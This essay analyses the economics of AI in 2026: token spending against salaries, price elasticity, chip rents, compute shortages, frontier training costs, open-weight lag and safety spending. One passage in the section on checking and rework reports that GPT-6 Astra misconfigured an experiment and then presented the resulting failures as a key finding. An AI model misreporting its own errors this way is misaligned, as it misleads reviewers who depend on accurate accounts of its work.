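The first line comes from Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain, interviewed by the Associated Press in ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026). She noted that for a company with 20,000 developers, $200 a month each is a cost that no manager had planned for. The total is $4 million a month, but that is only 1% of what the developers cost. She also said that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. If the $200 doubled every other month for a year, it would reach $12,800 a month per developer, or 64% of what each developer costs.

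At a 3% cost ratio, the $7,500 would buy work for which people would charge $250,000, which is a month's output from more than twelve engineers. It is hard to believe that these firms get that much from each employee's AI use. Either the ratio in everyday work is far above 3%, or much of what the agents produce is worth far less than a person would charge for it. The second is probably a large part of the explanation. Vincent Gusdorf, who heads AI analytics at the ratings agency Moody's, told the Associated Press, "It's very easy to create something you don't need with AI."

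Wang's clients often used one of Anthropic's most capable models for everything, including emails. Many firms now look for software that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive ones. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around the fields where the best models should matter most, such as chip design and finance, and left out government and real estate.

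Cost affected how much AI these companies used and which models they chose, though none stopped using it. Cost was therefore relevant, but these cases fall well short of showing that AI is more expensive than staff.

At AI developers, spending on AI can far exceed a salary. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that some AI researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to pay about 24 engineers $120 an hour for an eight-hour day. Agents completed, without human help, 46% of OpenAI's research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of its complex inference coding tasks. A lab racing its rivals may find the spending worthwhile because it is short of time and top researchers, and the cost ratio doesn't account for either shortage.

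### When the AI bill exceeds a salary

Suppose one engineer uses agents to rewrite a large program in three and a half months, and the AI bill is $120,000. Without AI, the job would have taken a team of five a year or two.

At $120 an hour, the team would have cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, and the AI bill is 5% to 10% of that. Including about $70,000 for the engineer's own three and a half months brings the total to between 8% and 16% of the team's cost. Even if five colleagues had helped full time for the whole period, the total would be about $540,000, or 23% to 45%.

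So the $120,000 AI bill would be larger than the pay of the engineer who ran it up, but the project would still be a bargain. A finance department that compared the bill only with that engineer's salary would want to stop the project.

The saving depends heavily on the estimate that a team would have taken a year or two, and a firm that used agents would never find out whether that was right. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old program already shows what the software should do and engineers can easily test its replacement against it.

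### What checking and rework add

Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks that are harder to specify and that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing charts. It graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had handed it in.

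Some of the errors would take an expert to notice. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, an error that a busy reviewer could easily miss.

In November Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its general index of AI ability. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard.

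Earlier sections calculated the cost of a failed attempt by assuming that the model tries again or a person does the whole job. In work like Epoch AI's, a person usually repairs what the model produced. Suppose checking costs 20% of what a person would charge for the job. A very crude estimate from the 65% score is that repair costs another 35%. Hong and colleagues warn that the score doesn't measure the share of time saved, because the models may have met the easier requirements, so 35% may well be too low. The table adds both costs to the inference costs from this section, and shows what would happen if better models cut the repair cost to 10%.

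| Inference cost, as a share of human cost | Where it comes from | Total with 35% repair | Total with 10% repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | The critic's median | 58% | 33% |
| 11% | Ord: GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | 66% | 41% |
| 33% | Ord: o3 at its sweet spot | 88% | 63% |
| 100% | Ord: GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | 155% | 130% |
| 292% | Ord: o3 at its limit | 347% | 322% |

With 35% repair, AI is cheaper than a person as long as inference costs less than 45% of what the person costs. The dispute between Ord and his critic matters to a buyer only if settling it could move that ratio across 45%. In the first two rows, it hardly matters which of them is right, and better work by the AI would save more than free inference. In the last two rows, better work could not make AI cheaper, because inference alone costs at least as much as the person.

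Ord's highest rates are for 2025 models, at prices he himself doubted. Even if prices fell only fivefold in a year, the slow end of the estimates for benchmark work, GPT-5's 100% would become 20% and the total would drop from 155% to 75%. The same fall the next year would take off another 16 points, leaving 59. Of those, 55 would be for people checking and repairing the work, which token prices don't affect.

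Those points can disappear suddenly for a particular task. Epoch AI's test originally included making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 now usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do also keeps the average score down, so the 65% covers work that models still get wrong and leaves out work they have already taken over.

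## Whether cheaper AI lowers total spending and demand for chips

A firm that pays less for each AI task can still end up with a larger AI bill, because the lower price leads it to use AI for more tasks. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. When it is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who studied the coal industry.

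### When a lower price raises spending

Elasticity, written e, measures how strongly use responds to price. If use varies as price to the power of −e, then spending, which is price times use, varies as price to the power of 1 − e. The table shows the effects of a tenfold price cut.

| e | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | About a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
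| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

When e is 0.5, there is already a rebound, because extra use cuts the buyer's saving from 90% to 68%. But spending rises only if e is above 1.

Demand for chips follows the same rule only if the price fell because each token takes less chip time. If providers have merely accepted a lower profit, each token takes as much chip time as before, and chip demand rises in step with use. With e at 0.5, a price cut of that kind reduces spending and still increases the demand for chips. (No provider has a margin large enough for a tenfold cut, but smaller cuts work the same way.)

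### What happened to spending

Several companies publish how many tokens their customers use and what they pay, which is enough to calculate an apparent e. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450% (Fortune, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz's *Jevons or Bust* uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The price per token there fell to about a third of its February level while use quintupled.

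Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that its gateway customers spent 37% more in July despite the lower price. Among businesses Ramp (2026) tracks, token use rose 37.1% and spending rose 8.9% in the four weeks to October 23. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports the largest monthly price drop, 39%, but doesn't name its data source.

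| Data | Price per token | Tokens used | Spending | Apparent e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, 2025 | −50% | +450% | +175% | 2.5 |
| a16z, since February | About −67% | +400% | About +67% | 1.5 |
| Vercel, July 2026 | −13.6% | +59% | +37% | 3.2 |
| Ramp, four weeks to October 23, 2026 | −21% | +37% | +9% | 1.4 |
| EconoTimes, November 2026 | −39% | +79% | +8% | 1.2 |

Every value is above 1, but the calculation assumes that the price cut caused all the growth in use, and use was growing anyway. Vercel (2026) reported that token use rose 29% in June while the price stayed flat. In May, its customers used more tokens even though the average price had risen almost 20%. For any positive e, price changes alone cannot explain either increase. Better models are the obvious explanation.

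A price cut raises spending only if spending then grows faster than it would have at the old price. If spending on Vercel's gateway would have grown by 29% in July, as it did in June, its actual growth of 37% implies that e was about 1.4 instead of 3.2. For Ramp's customers, the price cuts raised spending only if it would otherwise have grown by less than 8.9% in those four weeks. Underlying growth may well have been higher, since Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) found that average monthly token spending had grown 13-fold in the year to January 2026, or about 24% a month. Even if underlying growth was only 10%, e would be slightly below 1.

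The estimates are also pulled down by an error in the other direction, because some of the fall in the average price reflects the switch to cheaper models, which gives nobody a reason to use more. At most, these data support an e somewhere near 1 over a few months in 2026, meaning that price cuts changed total spending much less than they changed use. Over several years e could be higher, because firms need time to build products around cheaper tokens.

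### The heaviest users

Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Axios in late November that the companies that use AI most are "slowing down their spends the fastest", but Ramp's revised data no longer show the fall it first reported for August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that the top 1% of firms had cut their monthly spending per employee by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, and warned that late transactions might change the result. After those transactions came in, Ramp raised the August figure to $8,568, which is more than it had reported for July.

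In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still said this group's spending had peaked in July. A week later, Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) put the October figure at $10,200, up 9% from September.

The heaviest users haven't cut back, but their spending is probably growing more slowly. Growth of 9% a month is about 2.8-fold a year, far below 13-fold. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October, which would be about 22% over a year. Total spending depends mostly on a few firms, because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Most of these firms are in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian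 expects that work to suit cheap, fast models.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that a typical researcher uses around $600 a day, and some use more than $7,000.

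Cheaper tokens probably had little to do with this. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which the median researcher's use levels off at $150 to $165 a day into July and then climbs to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra, which cost customers twice as much per input token as its predecessor. The researchers don't pay the list price, so the dollar figure measures how much they use.

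At $600 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use $150 million in tokens over 250 working days, which is under 1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Five more doublings would raise the annual total to $4.8 billion. Twelve doublings would raise each researcher's use to about $2.5 million a day, so monthly doubling can't last a year, but it could add a lot to chip demand before it stops.

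### Why token prices fell while chip rents rose

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) noted that token prices and the rent for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, had moved in opposite directions all year. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing the data firm Silicon Data, reported that short-term rent for Nvidia's B200 chip was 28% higher in November than in May. Rent rose 22% under 12-month contracts and 14% under 24-month contracts. Rent for older chips rose less.

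The price of a token has to cover the rent of a chip for the time it takes to produce the token, plus the provider's margin. Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each chip-hour produces more tokens or the provider accepts a smaller margin. Suppose rent rises 28% and the token price halves, as Ramp's index roughly did between March and late October. If the margin stays the same, each chip-hour would have to produce 2.56 times as many tokens.

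Better chips and software explain part of that. In November Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing handled about 1.8 times as much work. The rest presumably came from customers switching to smaller models, heavier use of cached input, and thinner profit margins during the price war.

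Chip rents rose because use grew faster than chip time per token fell. How much a price cut raises demand for chips depends on the reason for the cut. In Ramp's October figures, the price fell 21% and token use rose 37%. Serving those tokens took 9% more chips if the whole price fall came from savings in chip time, and 37% more if it all came from thinner margins. A price war therefore benefits chip owners, at least until the companies cutting prices run short of money.

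Most chips also never reach the rental market that these indexes measure. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's total tripled in 2025. As OpenAI and Anthropic take a growing share, the supply left for everyone else grows more slowly than the total.

The rise in chip rents is less certain than the fall in token prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an advertised rate of $3.53 for the same month. That is 29% above the transaction price, a gap as large as the B200's rise over six months. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply". Among the newest chips that week, the B200's rent rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes'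 *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The shortage may be starting to ease, but a few weeks of conflicting figures aren't enough to tell.

### Supply and demand in tokens

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It assumed that every GB200 and GB300, Nvidia's leading chips at the end of 2025, was running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI calculated the theoretical speed, then adjusted it to match 111 real test runs, which lowered the estimate by more than a third. The result depended heavily on the length of the input. For requests with 1,000 tokens of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000.

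To estimate demand, Epoch AI started from two companies whose engineers use AI heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all matched Meta's rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second. At Apple's spending limit, they would need about 4 billion.

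Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold a year, while Google's token count and an estimate for all providers had both been growing about 10-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold each year. The dates below show when demand would overtake supply, counting from the end of 2025.

| Input per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Demand overtakes supply, low estimate | Demand overtakes supply, high estimate |
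|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 18 months |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | After 10 months | Already had |

The middle row is the most relevant because average coding requests have inputs of around 25,000 tokens. Its two dates are almost three years apart. The high estimate is generous because it assumes engineers spend up to Apple's limit. Supply could also be higher or lower than estimated. The chips Epoch AI counted made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing, but companies use many of them for research and training instead of serving customers.

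The 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI reported in November is faster than the 3.4-fold it had assumed. If that growth continued, the middle row's dates would move to six months and 4.4 years. Demand that grows 10-fold a year would still exceed supply eventually, unless the average request moved each year to a model that needs about half as much computing. That seems achievable, given how quickly small models have caught up with large ones. Capacity for large models could therefore run short while AI in general stayed plentiful.

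### Why long agent jobs strain memory

A model first processes all the input together and stores the intermediate results that providers reuse as cached input. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the stored results from memory, and they spend more time waiting for this data than calculating. The writing speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chips can read per second.

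In Epoch AI's example, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The chips read them once for all the users they are handling at the same time, so with hundreds of users, each one's share of that reading is small. The stored results can't be shared between users. They take up about 265 megabytes for a user whose text is 8,500 tokens long, and about 4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. About 1,800 users with texts of the shorter length, or about 120 with texts of the longer length, add as much reading as the parameters.

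An agent that keeps rereading its own history works with long inputs for most of the job. Caching means the chips don't have to process the old text again, but they still have to read the stored results for every token the agent writes. Longer inputs also need more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's calculation, serving more users at once stops raising output at about 870 users when inputs are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long.

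Longer requests cost much more per output token. If each chip in a 72-chip rack rents at the B200's late-November rate, the rack costs about $685 an hour. Using Epoch AI's supply figures, that works out to about 46 cents per million output tokens for the shortest requests and $18 for the longest. The gap would be smaller for real agents, because Epoch AI treated each request as new and counted the cost of processing its whole input.

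Speculative decoding makes the writing stage about three times as fast and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Chip makers are also increasing memory bandwidth 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power. That probably explains some of the faster growth in capacity for agents.

### How scarcity reaches users

Usage limits are the most visible sign of a computing shortage. Anthropic's customers ran into limits and outages in 2026. The company cut how much subscribers could use at peak hours and rewarded them for working at other times, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic's shortage was partly deliberate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much computing, and Axios reported that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much. Anthropic also schedules training outside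 peak hours.

Shortage also changes what customers pay and how. Flat monthly fees don't suit agents, because one person can run a hundred of them. The developer of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, ran up a $1.3 million bill in a month with about 100 agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is about $13,000 per agent, or 650 times the price of a $20 subscription. Even a cheaper setup would have cost $3,000 per agent.

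Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) describes heavy users' shock when one provider began billing them by use. OpenAI changed its subscription tiers in September as it launched its always-on assistants, and Albergotti (2026) took the change as a sign that the company was short of computing power in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*. OpenAI's Ultrafast service similarly lets customers pay to go ahead of others.

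Other customers move to cheaper models. Between April and June, open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from a ninth to nearly a third, and these models cost about a tenth of the average price. Over the same period the best closed models became more expensive, with the price per token rising about 12% in June alone. Customers saved money on routine work but kept paying for the best models where mistakes have serious consequences. Vercel (2026) found that Anthropic still received 70% to 80% of spending on coding agents and other work of this kind.

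Epoch AI expects a shortage to push this further, with the largest models going to the most productive uses and everyone else using smaller ones. If the shortage tripled the price of the earlier contract request to $6, someone with a single contract would hardly notice, but the firm with a million old files would probably use a smaller model or drop the idea. If small models keep catching up, that firm will later get today's quality at a low price, but its models will always be worse than the largest ones available at the time.

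Developers' own staff can use a model before anyone else can buy it. The firms with the most to gain and the money to pay come next. Fortune reported that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, had described a split between frontier AI for a few technology-heavy companies and "everyday" AI for the rest of the economy. Ramp's October figures show a similar divide. The median firm that pays for AI spends $16.32 per employee a month, about one six-hundredth of what the top 1% spend. That would buy seven of the 50-call agent jobs at Fable 5.2's list prices. So far, the low spending is probably due more to how little these firms use AI than to any shortage. If many of them began to use agents the way the top 1% do, they would compete for the same chips.

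## Who can afford to build the most capable systems

AI companies use the same chips to answer customers' requests and to develop their next models, and very few can now afford that development. Other companies still release models about as good as the leaders' were a few months earlier, apparently on much smaller budgets.

### What a frontier model costs to develop

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated what 41 leading models had cost to train. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. When they left out models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate, the rate was about threefold, close to the 3.1-fold that Korinek and Vipra reported.

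Machines are still worth something after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value the hardware lost during it. They assumed a loss of about 28% a year. At that rate, machines worth $800 million lose roughly $40 million in two months. They estimated that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the run cost $40 million, including electricity. A company that has to buy the machines therefore needs 20 times as much money as one that already has them.

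They projected from this trend that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Published estimates since then have been below the trend. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's figures, shows the most expensive run up to July 2026 at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, or about $400 million, compared with about $740 million on the trend. It's hard to tell whether growth has slowed, because Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025 and may be missing the most expensive runs.

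Company budgets have grown faster than 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an average of about $108 million a day. That daily figure is more than twice the cost of GPT-4's final training run, although it includes the cost of serving customers.

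OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and half to serve customers. At the same split, research computing would cost about $25 billion in 2026. Research made up a larger share of OpenAI's 2025 payments to Microsoft, and at that share it would cost about $32 billion.

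Few companies could afford $25 billion a year for research alone, but the leaders didn't start with that much money. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. On those figures, it used only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach the frontier, because customers paid for most of the rest. It also began when a year's computing cost less than half a billion dollars. A newcomer would have to pay today's costs before it had any customers, so it would need investors or a parent company willing to fund it for several years.

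### Why followers can spend less

OpenAI's final training runs made up about a tenth of its research computing in 2024, as an earlier section described. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked at MiniMax and Z.ai to check whether this was typical.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
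|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as its final run. In this table, total spending is between 4 and 10 times the cost of the final runs. This is partly because experiments leave chips idle more often, so a dollar spent on them buys less computing.

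The Chinese companies did not publish the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of calculations each run needed. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ calculations takes 5.6 million chip-hours on chips that can do 989 trillion calculations a second but work at 25% of that speed. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs $11 million. Denain and Wu allowed for chips working at 15% to 35% of top speed and rents of $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost between $6 million and $28 million. The shares for the two Chinese companies are therefore rough.

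If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can skip much of the search. In the extreme case, a follower who knew every choice OpenAI had made in 2024 would have had to pay only for the final training runs, about $480 million instead of $5 billion. Real followers learn less than that, but they still learn a lot from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of released models. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look.

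Companies behind the leader can also train on its models' answers, which is called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. Collecting them would have been cheap. At Sonnet 5.5's current price, 13 million exchanges with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each would cost about $156,000. Exchanges ten times as long would still cost only about 1% as much as MiniMax's research computing. MiniMax would also have had to pay for training on the answers, but Anthropic had already paid to develop a model that could write them.

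A company that copies should spend more of its budget on final runs and less on experiments. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo. Without it the share falls to about 12%, though that understates the true figure because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Three companies are too few to settle how much followers save by copying. Followers come close to the leaders with so little money, which is stronger evidence that copying saves them something.

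### How much of the world's computing the leaders use

Budgets matter partly because rivals bid for the same limited supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five leading developers had in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, an older AI chip. The last column assumes that 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of the world's total |
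|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half. Some of the rest went to other language-model developers, companies that host open-weight models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

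OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so the companies that own it have a say in who can build the most capable systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's three main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first and might learn about its business from its orders. It is now arranging its own data centers, which partners will build and manage, and expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent on them over five years.

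SpaceXAI shows that having the chips isn't enough either. In 2026 it rented Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. That is roughly half of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A developer with chips but fewer customers can apparently do better by renting the chips out.

Epoch AI used a simple calculation to show why the leaders can't keep growing at this speed. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and passes 80% within five years. More recently, Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate, the two companies' share would reach 80% in about three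 years.

After that they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling the total every year would require more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centers every year, even though chips keep improving. It expects that spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

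Slower growth wouldn't stop progress, because a company can train new models on the chips it already has, and buying more at a constant rate still adds to its supply. Slower growth might also help followers, who would no longer be trying to match a budget that quadruples.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The difference in scores is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured a lag of three months, so the lag has grown slightly while the leaders' budgets have multiplied. One would expect roughly this pattern if copying were much cheaper than discovery.

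Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind the leading ones. *How far behind are open models*, by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The results suggest that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference may arise because the companies hosting the open models for the private tests ran them in ways that lowered their quality.

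A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and nobody could yet say how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

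Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, averaging seven, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American.

Other companies have joined them. The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Ergo gives buyers an American alternative to Chinese models, but it's weak evidence that smaller companies can afford to build such a model, because Amazon's budget is among the largest in the world and it can recover the cost of a free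 model by renting out the computers that run it.

### What developers choose to build

A company that has to recover billions will favor models that bring in revenue. According to MiniMax's accounts, Hailuo earned 32.7% of the company's revenue in 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo took about 40% of the computing for MiniMax's final runs, though they could place its cost only between $5 million and $51 million. They note that companies tend to spend more on training the models that matter most to their business.

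At the frontier, the paying customers are mostly firms that want coding and agents. Epoch AI names these as the areas where demand grew fastest in early 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to September. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook's note for investors, *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), treats this dependence as a risk, because Anthropic's revenue would narrow if companies stopped increasing their spending on coding.

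Developers have another reason to prefer coding: they use coding models heavily themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. PitchBook reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic puts into use. Besides bringing in revenue, a better coding model therefore cuts the cost of developing the next model much more than, say, a better tutoring model would.

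Small languages have neither advantage. Suppose two million people speak a language and one in a hundred of them pays $5 a month. That comes to $1.2 million a year, less than an eighth of what each of Anthropic's 250 largest customers brings in. Collecting text in the language and hiring speakers to test the model costs about the same however few people speak it. Developers are therefore likely to neglect small languages, but there is little hard evidence that they do so for this reason. Models still pick up some ability in a language from general training text, and anyone can train an open-weight model further in their own language without paying for the original.

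Poor users have better access to AI than this reasoning suggests. Epoch AI estimates that around one billion people use OpenAI's products, many of them for free. Advertising can also fund free services, although it pushes development toward what advertisers want. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI computing in mid-2025 for systems such as those choosing which posts and advertisements people see. People with no money may therefore get plenty of AI, but AI that developers designed mainly for programmers or advertisers.

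### Whether cost crowds out safety work

Safety tests use chips and researchers that could be earning money elsewhere. OpenAI spent about 57 cents to deliver each dollar of service in 2025, so when its machines were full, each dollar of computing it used for safety tests would have meant giving up roughly $1.75 of revenue. How much developers spend on safety is unclear, because neither OpenAI's published accounts nor Anthropic's total for computing separates it from other work.

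Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz argues that the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He took it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

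A month later Anthropic did slow down a little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend).

A delay like this may cost a company less than it seems. Anthropic was short of capacity for customers, so it can use some of the chips meant for training to serve them. The larger risk is losing ground to competitors. A company with $131 billion in hand can take that risk more easily than one that needs an impressive new model to raise its next funding round. But a company that can afford safety work may still not do it, and a six-week delay is only a small test of whether it will.

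Success could bring further costs. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating research progress. Meeting it would trigger stricter safety rules just when moving fast had become most valuable.

### Whether a lag of months spreads control

For many uses a lag of a few months makes little difference. A firm that needs its contracts summarized can wait four months for an open-weight model that does it well enough. Once the firm has its own copy, the developer can't raise the price or withdraw the model. Control over AI at that level of ability does spread quickly.

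When people use AI to compete with each other, the lag matters much more. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every three months, as METR's data suggest, a model four months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long. If the leader's agents can do eight-hour jobs, the follower's can do jobs of about three hours. If the real lag is eight months, the follower's limit is about an hour and a quarter. A trading firm that always has the weaker agents could lose consistently even though its own agents improve every month.

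The measured lag also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it excludes internal models like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. The lag would probably grow if leading companies waited longer to release their best models, because followers can't distill a model they have no access to. Leading companies need the revenue from new models, but one that earned enough from older models, or valued its head start in research more than sales, might delay release anyway.

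Open-weight models spread control only to a limited extent. A model with a trillion parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so most people who use one rely on a company with suitable machines. Customers may also stay with a closed model after a rival has caught up. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts, because open-weight models don't come with the software that ties a large customer's systems to Claude.

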